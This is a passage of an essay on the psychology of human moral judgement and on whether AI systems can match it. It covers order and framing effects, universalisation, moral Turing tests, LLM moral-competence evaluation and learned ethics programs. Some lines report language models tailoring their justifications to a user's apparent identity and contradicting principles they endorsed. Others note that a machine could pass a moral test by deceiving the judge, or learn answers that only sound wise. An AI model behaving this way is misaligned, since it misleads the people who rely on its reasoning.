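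In the experiment most closely tied to this idea, Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to perform pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. Although the volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who only watched or who made similar movements that did not imitate violence. This is what we would expect if people are averse to the action itself, although a bodily reaction is not a moral judgement. Researchers still use the distinction. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) cites the persistence of model-free decisions as evidence that people do not choose between ways of judging simply by how much mental effort they can spare.

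John Mikhail proposed that people have a moral grammar, a set of unconscious rules comparable to those that let speakers recognise a well-formed sentence. On this view, the mind first analyses an act into its intentions, means and side effects, and then applies the rules. One rule resembles the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The man on the footbridge is a means because his body stops the train, whereas the harm to the workman on the siding is a side effect because the plan would work just as well if he were absent.

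Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports data relevant to this proposal. They asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy, to rate such cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Each participant rated a switch case and one other, in which the agent either pushes the victim by hand or pulls a lever that drops the victim in front of the train. On average, participants rated pushing 5.3, dropping 4.5 and the switch 3.7.

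Mikhail's rule predicts the gap between the dropping and switch cases. But it cannot explain why pushing seemed worse than dropping, because the victim is a means in both cases. The two gaps were about the same size, each roughly half a standard deviation, so physical contact apparently affected the verdicts as much as the distinction between means and side effects did. Yet when asked about the principle, no more than 16% of the philosophers said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally worse.

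A full grammar would also have to specify how much intention matters for each kind of wrong. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) repeated a study that had found no difference between kinds, and found a small one. The original data also showed this difference once the researchers used a statistical model suited to rating scales.

### When people think a rule may be broken

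Dr Lind often has to decide whether the hospital's rule suits the case at hand. Sydney Levine and colleagues have studied how people answer that kind of question. One method is universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone actually did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

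*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm is done, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's act is equally harmless in both versions, and no rule forbids it, but 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first version and 44% in the second.

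Participants may have inferred an unspoken rule from the others' restraint. A second experiment tested this by keeping the restraint the same and varying the danger to the fish. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% accepted John's act, compared with 51% when more than five hooks would destroy the stock.

Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula. Let U(n) be how well things go for everyone if n people act, and let m be the number who would act if they felt free to. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

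P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(m)) + β))

where τ is how strongly the comparison affects the verdict and β is a general lean towards or against permission. If things would go much worse with m people acting than with none, U(0) − U(m) is large and P is close to zero. An ordinary calculation of consequences would instead compare the present situation with one in which John alone uses the hook.

Not everyone reasons this way. When the same participants judged several versions with different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The remaining 27% changed their verdicts, mostly at the number that would endanger the fish. Still, universalisation seems to be widespread. *How universal is universalization?* used a video game to test 2,652 people in 20 countries and found that universalisation influenced judgements about rule-breaking in every country,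 though more strongly in some than in others.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 participants about 25 cases of queue-jumping in a delicatessen, at an airport and outside a bathroom. One customer has dropped a soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich. Approval varied by degrees from case to case. A flat rule against queue-jumping would have produced uniform disapproval, and an exception for people who do not want the main service would have divided the cases cleanly into two groups. Among the questions about consequences, answers about how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue correlated most closely with the verdicts. This does not show that expected consequences shaped the verdicts, because people who already approve may be more optimistic about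 the consequences.

People may also imagine a negotiation when they judge an act. In *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), a stranger offers Hank a sum such as $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away. Property rules forbid this, but the neighbour might well agree to it for a share of a large enough sum. The study found that neither rules nor total benefit could explain people's verdicts unless this kind of imagined agreement also played some part.

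*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024) combines these findings into one theory. On this theory, the ideal verdict is what everyone affected would agree to, but working that out takes effort, so people often use rules or quick estimates of consequences instead. In support, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found in *Resource-rational moral judgment* that people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful thinking as the stakes rose. The theory drew more than two dozen published commentaries in June 2026. Some commentators doubt that agreement is the ideal behind all moral thinking, and Levine and her co-authors revised parts of the theory in reply to the commentaries.

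This research fits Dr Lind's situation better than the trolley cases do. Dr Lind might consider departing from the rule that favours the best chance of survival because Mr Hale has refused ventilation. Things would go well if every doctor felt free to do the same, and Mr Hale could hardly object. The same test would rule out an exception made simply because Dr Lind liked Ms Ortiz better.

### How order and wording change verdicts

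Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their study mainly to test whether expertise protects people from irrelevant influences. They varied the order in which participants saw the two train cases. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
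| Pushing the victim | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Dropping the victim | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Pulling the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Since 4 is the neutral point, order alone moved the average verdict on the switch from mildly good to very slightly bad. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases, with 24% rating the switch the same as pushing when the switch came first and 45% when it came second.

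The philosophers were no more resistant to the effect of order than the other academics. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases alike when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, but the effect of order was no smaller.

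Wording mattered even more. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Participants read the same outcomes described either by how many people would "be saved" or by how many would "die". Among philosophers who saw this problem or a similar one first, 32% chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 79% under the "die" wording. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

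One defence is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem, but preferences there moved closer to an even split. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, order also changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, but their later study did not reproduce that result.

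The field's replication record is otherwise fairly good. *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy* reports that 20 research teams repeated 40 studies and obtained the original result about 70% of the time.

### How people judge and how they judge at their best

Human moral judgement is therefore varied and inconsistent. People use different methods on the same case, and one person's verdict can depend on which case came before. What people say about a case can also differ from what they do. In an experiment that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, participants believed that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, which they could divert to a single mouse by pressing a button. Of these participants, 16% let the five mice be shocked, whereas 34% of people who only read about the situation said they would.

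This doesn't mean that every verdict is equally good. A person who chooses differently when "200 of 600 people will be saved" is reworded as "400 will die" has made a mistake at least once, whichever programme is right, because the facts have not changed. Someone judging at their best must at least know the relevant facts and give the same answer when the facts are the same. They should probably also respond only to features they would defend as morally important, and hardly anyone would defend the order in which two cases appear.

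The experiments cannot define good judgement without help from moral theory. Careful thought does not seem to push verdicts consistently in one direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Comparing options can have a different effect. In *Principled moral sentiment and flexibility moral judgment and decision making*, people who judged a harmful policy on its own were influenced by the moral rules they held, whereas people who saw both options side by side attended to total harm. A utilitarian will think the second group judged better, but Ross would ask which duties they had overlooked.

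A hospital can still guard against the clearer errors. It could show each patient's chances of both survival and death, and have a second doctor review the two patients in the opposite order. If the doctors disagreed, they would at least know that the case needed another look.

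## What it would mean for a machine to match human judgement

People disagree about moral cases, and one person may judge the same case differently on different days, so "matching human judgement" could mean several things. A machine could give the same verdicts as people, or give reasons for its verdicts that people accept. It could also reach its verdicts because of the considerations that make them right, or understand why they are right. A machine might meet one of these standards and fail another.

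### Giving the same verdicts

The simplest test is to give a machine cases that people have already judged and count how often it agrees with them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or people paid to judge cases online.

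Matching human judgement has little value when the people are wrong. In 1960, most doctors still favoured hiding a cancer diagnosis from the patient, so a system trained on their verdicts would have scored very highly for agreement by recommending deception. Agreement also does not show that a system has done any moral thinking, since a pollster can predict how a town will vote on the death penalty without having a view about it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for measuring how well models predict verdicts instead of how well they reason.

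When people disagree, a tester has to combine their verdicts into one answer before scoring anything. Snoswell and colleagues object that different methods give different results, and that the combined verdicts may be inconsistent. Suppose three doctors discuss whether Mr Hale should lose first place in the ranking. They agree that he should if and only if he meant his refusal of ventilation and the bed would do him little good without ventilation.

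| | Did he mean it? | Is the bed of little use to him without ventilation? | Should he lose first place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A system that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

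### Giving reasons that people accept

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it into a moral Turing test in 2000 by restricting the conversation to moral questions. The machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. This test avoids the need to decide first which moral theory is correct.

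A machine could fail this test because its answers were noticeably better than a person's. Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if it does no worse than the person. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred the moral explanations of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to those of university students, but could tell which were the machine's, perhaps because they seemed better.

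It is less clear what passing a moral Turing test would prove. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three interpretations of Turing's original test. On the first, thinking is just behaving as if you think. On the second, success is evidence that the machine can imitate or duplicate the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the third, whether a machine thinks depends on how we react to it in the game. *The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends the moral version as a sufficient test of acting morally. If Bohn is right, a machine that passes acts morally, though one that fails might do so too.

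Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the test mainly because it rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning badly in the way that people do. They prefer verification, in which designers build a system that represents its norms explicitly and decides by them, so that others can check how it will behave. Verification would suit a small triage program but is much harder with a language model, which does not work from a list of norms. Yet the objection to imitation applies more strongly to language models than to older programs, because training on human writing makes them good at producing what a person would write. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a language model judges as a person does.

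A machine may give good reasons that played no part in its verdict. Suppose the hospital's system always puts the patient who arrived first at the top of its ranking, and a language model then writes an explanation. When Ms Ortiz arrives first, the explanation is that the bed would raise her chance of survival by 45 percentage points. Everyone accepts this, and it is a good reason, but the system didn't use it. If Mr Hale had arrived an hour earlier, the system would have put him first and the model would have written a justification for that instead. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that checked whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis of its verdicts. Haidt thinks people's explanations often have the same fault, but that is little reason to accept it in a machine that ranks patients.

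### Reaching verdicts because of what matters

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in Nature in 2026, addresses this problem by separating moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, describes moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs for any reason, and moral competence as producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The system that ranks patients by time of arrival performs well on the day Ms Ortiz arrives first, but it lacks moral competence because it doesn't use those considerations.

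Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well when many people use it. A hospital can check a system's past rankings, but it also needs some idea of how the system will rank patients unlike any it has ranked before.

Haas and colleagues identify three main difficulties in testing for competence. The first is that a model may be repeating what it has read. Its training text includes the well-known moral dilemmas and much of the commentary on them, so testers need new questions, designed so that a model cannot succeed by guessing what they want to hear. The second is that models are brittle, which means that small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In one case they mention, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.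 Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Haas and colleagues therefore propose running each scenario several times with different wording and formats.

Another difficulty, which the paper calls moral multidimensionality, is that the importance of a fact depends on its context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The paper proposes substituting many such details into each question, some morally relevant and some not, to see which change the verdict.

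The remaining difficulty is pluralism, the variation in moral norms between cultures and between areas of life. No question, however clever, will remove that variation. The authors suggest that the world may need to work together to develop separate evaluations for different cultures.

### The bed case with one fact reversed

The substitution test is easy to try on the bed case. Suppose, for simplicity, that both patients accept every treatment. As before, Mr Hale's chance of survival is 70% with the bed and 60% without it, while Ms Ortiz's is 55% with it and 10% without it. A language model chooses Ms Ortiz and explains that the bed would help her more. For anyone who wants to save as many lives as possible, this is the right verdict and a good reason.

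The tester then changes only the chances without the bed, to 10% for Mr Hale and 45% for Ms Ortiz. The model chooses Ms Ortiz again.

| Version | Bed adds for Mr Hale | Bed adds for Ms Ortiz | Choice that saves more lives on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 points | 45 points | Ms Ortiz |
| Chances without the bed changed | 60 points | 10 points | Mr Hale |
| Original figures, patients described in the opposite order | 10 points | 45 points | Ms Ortiz |

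In the changed version, Mr Hale would gain more from the bed, has the better chance with it and is in greater danger without it, so nothing supports choosing Ms Ortiz. The size of the benefit therefore probably wasn't what led the model to choose her the first time. It may have learned from similar puzzles that the right answer is usually the patient with the less impressive figure. If it repeats that the bed would help her more, its explanation is now false, and there is less reason to trust its earlier one.

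One wrong answer could be a slip, so the tester should try other numbers and wordings. The tester should also make changes that ought not to matter, such as describing the patients in the opposite order, because a model that switched its verdict after every change would pass the reversal test but be useless on a ward.

Passing both kinds of test would still not prove much. A program that only subtracted one percentage from another would get every version in the table right. But it would fail as soon as the tester restored Mr Hale's refusal of ventilation, because it responds to one relevant fact and ignores the others. Haas and colleagues therefore want to vary many details, not just one.

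Snoswell and colleagues add that a good judge must first find the relevant facts, an ability they call moral sensitivity. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models raw information to search through. The others used short descriptions of facts already selected for relevance, and in their view that selection is 99% of the work. A more realistic test would give the model both patients' full records, with the refusal somewhere in a nurse's notes. A harder test would leave the refusal out, as in the original case, and check whether the model asked what Mr Hale wanted. Only three of the papers tested whether models could recognise that they needed more information.

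### Understanding why an act is right

A person can know that an act is right, and even know the reason, without really understanding it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains moral understanding as a grasp of reasons that consists of six abilities. If Dr Lind understands why Ms Ortiz should have the bed, Dr Lind can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why she should have it;
2. explain why in Dr Lind's own words;
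3. work out from the reasons that she should have it;
4. draw the right conclusion from similar reasons in a similar case;
5. give the right reasons when told only that she should have it;
6. give the right reasons for a similar conclusion in a similar case.

A student who has memorised "Ms Ortiz should have the bed because it would help her more" knows the verdict and the reason for it, but may have no idea what to do when the ward has one dialysis machine and two patients with failing kidneys. According to Hills, such a student lacks understanding, which comes from practice and which people cannot usually pass on just by stating the answer.

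Hills thinks understanding matters partly because an action has moral worth only if it is right and done for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills imagines another who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but does not act on the reasons that make giving correct change right. Dr Lind would be in a similar position after approving a ranking without knowing what supported it.

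A written examination could test all six abilities, and a language model might pass it. But Hills also requires the person to judge that the act is right and that these are the reasons why. An examination cannot show whether a model judges anything or only produces sentences that would express a judgement if a person wrote them, because that depends on what kind of thing the model is.

Some philosophers think Hills's list leaves something out. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters for acquiring it. A doctor who once spent a week on a ventilator may immediately see why Mr Hale dreads it, while a colleague with all six abilities needs him to explain. A machine has no such memory, but neither do most doctors, who learn from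 their patients what being on a ventilator is like. Language models train on many accounts of illness, so their lack of first-hand experience seems to be a handicap rather than proof that they cannot understand.

### Reasonableness instead of agreement

Snoswell and colleagues propose that we stop scoring models by their agreement with human verdicts. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral cases, so testers can expect to find a "ground truth", a correct answer to mark against, only in extreme cases. People who live alongside others with different moral views usually expect one another to be reasonable, rather than to reach the same conclusions, and Snoswell and colleagues think we should expect machines to be reasonable too.

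On their account, which draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. A reasonable agent might miss one line about ventilation in a 200-page record, but not if it were the opening sentence. People can cooperate with such an agent because they can predict how it will respond to reasons and take precautions against its errors.

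Disagreement does not prove that moral questions have no right answers, but the argument requires only that testers have no agreed way of finding them. A more serious problem is that somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. Doctors in 1960 would have put hiding a cancer diagnosis well within the acceptable range. The proposal therefore reduces the disagreement but does not remove it.

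Consistency can only mean treating similar cases alike under the same instructions, because Snoswell and colleagues want models to be steerable, so that users and communities can direct them towards different moral outlooks within reasonable limits. One hospital might tell a model to favour the best chance of survival, and another the greatest benefit. With the original figures, the model should choose Mr Hale in the first hospital and Ms Ortiz in the second.

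Even so, these standards are more useful than agreement. A tester can tell that a model's verdict changes with the order in which the patients are listed, even without knowing which patient should get the bed. The standards also don't penalise a model for reaching a defensible minority view.

### Whose judgement, and what if the machine's is better?

Comparing mach judgement with human judgement requires deciding which people to use. People paid to judge cases online may differ from the patients a decision affects. Experts are not clearly a better choice, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other academics. A model that reproduced this effect would be more like a person but a worse judge, so it makes more sense to compare machines with people judging at their best.

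Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter that current systems do not have moral competence, though future ones might. These views are compatible if the first is about how good the systems' reasoning is and the second is about what produces it.

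A system that judged better than most people would disagree with them wherever they were wrong. It would therefore not replicate human judgement in the sense of giving the same verdicts, and it might also fail the original moral Turing test. That would be a poor reason to call it a worse judge, because the disagreement would come from avoiding people's mistakes. Similarly, a person who becomes wiser than their neighbours still judges as a human being.

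It would be harder to recognise that the system was better. A system that disagrees with nearly everyone could be wise or broken, and its low score for agreement would not show which, but its reasons might. A doctor in 1960 who believed in telling dying patients the truth could have pointed out that they had decisions to make and that most would want to know, and sceptical colleagues could have asked their own patients. A machine with an unpopular view could also give reasons that people could check. If nobody could follow or check them, a hospital could not tell insight from error and would be right not to rely on them when allocating a bed.

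## Whether moral judgement can be programmed or learned

Some philosophers think that no machine could match human moral judgement, however much the technology improves. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue for this as part of a case against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human operator. In outline, their argument is:

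1. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Neither premise is specific to weapons, so the argument applies equally to software that allocates hospital beds. Purves and colleagues admit that either premise could be false. If both are true, the conclusion holds for all machines, present and future.

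Purves and colleagues cite McDowell and Dancy to show that moral judgement resists codification, but they also cite philosophers who believe in moral principles. Mill thought that every rule of conduct has exceptions, and Hooker says that it can take sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. Someone can therefore accept that moral judgement resists codification without being a particularist. Purves and colleagues say much less about why machines can only follow rules. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer works through separate, explicit instructions and so cannot reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human skills. Whether that is true depends on how people build such systems.

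### Rules that programmers write

The claim that machines can only follow rules fits top-down systems best. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, writes their rules in the form F₁, …, Fₙ → A, which means "if a situation has all these features, do A". A robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine might have the rule "if he refuses the medicine and could die without it, alert his family".

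Whether the robot should alert them also depends on other things, such as whether he can make his own decisions and whether his family is overbearing. A programmer could add the condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned" about his health. But people show appropriate concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else, so the robot would need further rules to recognise it. This is Kant's regress again, and a computer has no judgement of its own to stop it.

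Even written law is hard for a machine to follow. Schieman gives three reasons in *LAWS and the Law*: rules are of very different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying one rule may require reasoning about everything else one knows.

### Rules that a program learns from cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a program to work out for itself how to rank conflicting duties. They named one program W.D., after Ross, whose list of duties it used. Another, MedEthEx, used three duties from medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. It dealt with cases in which a patient refuses treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

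For each training case, a person enters numbers showing how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, and states which option ethicists think is right. The program then searches for a rule that fits all the cases. The simplified example below uses invented cases, with ratings in words instead of numbers.

| Case | Is the refusal fully autonomous? | What the patient stands to lose | Right option |
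|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Yes | Life | Accept |
| Refuses the same antibiotic in a panic | No | Life | Try again |
| Refuses a mild sleeping pill in a panic | No | Very little | Accept |

The two antibiotic patients stand to lose the same thing, so the program infers that the doctor's decision should depend on whether the refusal is autonomous. The sleeping pill case shows that autonomy is not the only factor. The program therefore learns that a doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient has a lot to lose. MedEthEx actually learned a very similar rule.

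In this hybrid approach, people choose the duties and the program learns how to rank them. Graff objects that people still make most of the ethical judgements. Before the program could advise Dr Lind about Mr Hale, someone would have to enter a number for how autonomous his refusal of ventilation was, which is the hardest question in the case. Graff raises the same objection to GenEth, the Andersons' later program, and adds that some morally important facts will not fall under any duty on the list.

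### Reasons that defeat other reasons

In a more recent design, the agent learns from being told what it did wrong. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues proposed the design in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), and Dargasz built a prototype for *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). It extends reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the test world, a simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It can knock people into the water, others fall in by accident, and anyone who falls in drowns unless the robot pulls them out.

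The usual way to make such a robot behave well is to adjust its rewards, for example by taking away 10 points when it knocks someone into the water and adding 15 when it rescues someone. Dargasz objects that this hides a moral decision in the choice of numbers. With these numbers, the robot would knock one person into the water to rescue another, though perhaps nobody meant to decide whether it should.

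The reason-based robot has default rules instead. Each links a fact to an obligation and holds unless a conflicting rule of higher rank defeats it, so these rules are more like Ross's prima facie duties than like exceptionless principles. Learning goes as follows:

1. The robot has the rules "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them", but no ranking between them.
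2. Someone is drowning, and another person on the bridge blocks the way. Both rules apply, and the robot cannot obey both.
3. It picks one at random, say the rule to wait. A filter then blocks every action that conflicts with waiting, and the swimmer drowns.
4. A human judge, or a program standing in for one, tells the robot that it should have carried out the rescue because someone was drowning.
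5. The robot ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule. The next time this conflict arises, it goes to the rescue.

If the robot had lacked the rescue rule, the same feedback would have added it. In Dargasz's first tests, the prototype learned reasons this way and acted on them. People can also inspect its reasons and correct them one at a time, which they cannot easily do with a table of rewards.

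However, one correction produces a fixed ranking, so the robot then puts rescue first even if the person on the bridge would certainly die and the swimmer has almost no chance. A judge who objected would contradict the earlier feedback, and Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. Dancy would expect this problem because he thinks the force of a reason varies with the circumstances. The robot also receives facts such as "someone is drowning" as ready-made labels. A hospital version could learn from a single mistake to respect refusals of ventilation, but only if somebody had recorded the refusal.

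These designs do not refute the claim that machines can only follow rules. Both the Andersons' programs and the delivery robot work from an explicit list of rules, even though the machines generated some of those rules themselves.

### Learning from human verdicts

A neural network is a program with many numerical settings, which a computer adjusts until the network's answers match a set of examples, so nobody has to specify which features matter. Graff reports that Dancy himself suggested in 1999 that such networks might learn morality, and that Marcello Guarini later trained one on the verdicts of 60 college students. The network then classified new cases with some accuracy.

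Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, applied this idea on a much larger scale. Its developers trained a language model on the Norm Bank, their collection of about 1.7 million human verdicts. Users could type in a situation and receive an answer such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi was more robust than earlier models to small changes in context. Critics objected that the verdicts came from too narrow a group of people, and that the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgement when it only represented what the people in the data had said.

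Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose language models answer moral questions without a dedicated dataset of moral judgements. They acquire their moral responses in three ways.

One way a model can learn about morality is from ordinary text. It will better predict how a story continues after a broken promise if it has learned that broken promises make people angry. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect broad moral categories, such as care and fairness, in a model's internal activity. This suggests that models can form moral concepts without anyone teaching them morality as a subject. However, these concepts are not always stable. Other studies cited in the paper found that models gave verdicts that conflicted with principles they had endorsed, or adjusted their justifications to suit the user's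 apparent identity.

In the next stage, human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to adjust the model. If raters prefer answers that ask what Mr Hale wants before recommending a treatment, the model will ask more often. It will also learn to produce whatever else raters like, including answers that merely sound wise.

Developers also use written principles. In "constitutional AI", a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and is then trained on the improved versions. Unlike programmed rules, these principles are written in ordinary language, and they are often very general. To choose the less harmful of two answers, a model needs some grasp of what counts as harm, which it gets mostly from the text it was trained on.

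### Hidden rules and built-in assumptions

A defender of Purves and colleagues could reply that a neural network still follows rules, even though they are hidden among billions of learned numbers. Whether this reply works depends on what "rules" means.

It is plausible that nobody can reduce moral judgement to moral rules, such as "respect a competent patient's refusal", but there is no reason to think that machines can only follow rules of this kind. Developers do not give a language model a complete moral code from which to deduce its answers. If the model has nevertheless formed such a code in training, and judges well by using it, then moral judgement can be reduced to rules after all.

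If "rules" instead means any instructions that a computer can carry out, then machines do only follow rules. But McDowell and Dancy were arguing against codes that a person could state and apply, and they give no reason to think that a computer's instructions could never produce good moral judgement. A language model's instructions are mostly for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is about promises or patients. If a computer could simulate a human brain in enough detail, instructions of this kind would reproduce human judgement.

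The argument therefore fails because no single meaning of "rules" makes both premises plausible. Dreyfus's point about tacit knowledge is also weaker now that language models have learned to hold a natural conversation in English, since nobody has ever written down all the rules for doing so. A critic can still say that a learned system gets difficult moral cases wrong, but that is a claim about particular systems that only testing can settle.

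Learning does not free designers from making moral assumptions, however. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that every learning system needs assumptions about which patterns to look for, and uses a standard formula to show why. If a program chooses among |H| possible rules, and one of them is correct, the number of random examples that is enough for it to learn is

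n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

where ε is the share of new cases it may get wrong and δ is the risk that it does worse than that.

Suppose that a program must learn from doctors' verdicts which patients should have priority, and that patients differ in ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible patients. If the program makes no assumptions, it has to consider all 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of dividing these patients into two groups. With ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 14,300 verdicts, far more than there are possible patients. If the program considers only rules that require some facts, exclude others and ignore the rest, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules, and 280 verdicts are enough.

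The saving has a moral drawback, because under such restricted rules no fact can count in favour of one patient and against another. The designer has therefore ruled out Dancy's holism before the program processes any cases. Large neural networks rely on much weaker assumptions, and Stenseke notes that they generalise better in practice than anyone can fully explain. But people still choose the training text, the raters and the goal, so Stenseke doubts that learning systems can produce genuinely new moral insight. That conclusion seems too hasty, since people don't choose their upbringing either, and some later criticise it.

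### Noticing what matters

Graff accepts that neural networks are more flexible than explicit rules but thinks they face another obstacle in acquiring moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts matter and how. On this view, people can learn it from a few examples because they already have similar bodies and feelings, find the same things painful or funny, and recognise a rebuke. Wittgenstein called this shared background a form of life. A neural network does not share it, so it may extend a series of moral examples as strangely as Wittgenstein's pupil who, when told to keep adding two, wrote 1004 after 1000.

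Suppose a care robot looks after a forgetful patient who must avoid gluten. It learns from examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. Then a shop starts selling gluten-free bread. A human carer would know that the point was to protect him from gluten, but the robot may have learned to react to anything that looks like bread, in which case it would restrict his freedom for no reason. Image-recognition networks have made stranger mistakes. Researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon.

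Graff gives two reasons to doubt that more training examples would solve the problem. A moral situation can include tones of voice and shared memories that are hard to put into a training example. Society also keeps changing, so new cases will differ from old ones in ways that no designer foresaw.

People make moral mistakes too, but Graff thinks we can correct them in ways that do not work on machines. We can ask a person "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" and tell from the response whether they have understood. With a neural network, all we can do is add more labelled examples and hope they correct the mistake. Graff concludes that a learned system might judge as well as a good person, but that nobody could reliably know this in advance.

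This is a good objection to a network that learns only from labels such as "right" and "wrong". It is weaker against language models, because people can explain things to them. If a carer tells a language model why the patient avoids bread, the model can work out that the gluten-free loaf is harmless. Part of the objection still applies, because training on human writing makes a model likely to answer "I see your point" whether or not its later behaviour will change. Correcting a model in one conversation also does not normally change how it treats other users. A hospital that corrected its system would have to test it on new cases before trusting it.

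Sensitivity also depends on what information a system receives. Dr Lind can hear how frightened Mr Hale sounds, but a system that reads only the record cannot. Some models can process sound and images, so this partly depends on what the hospital connects them to. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* considers the more radical possibility that moral sensitivity depends on bodily processes, such as hormones and sensations from inside the body, though even a machine without a body could have asked Mr Hale what he wanted.

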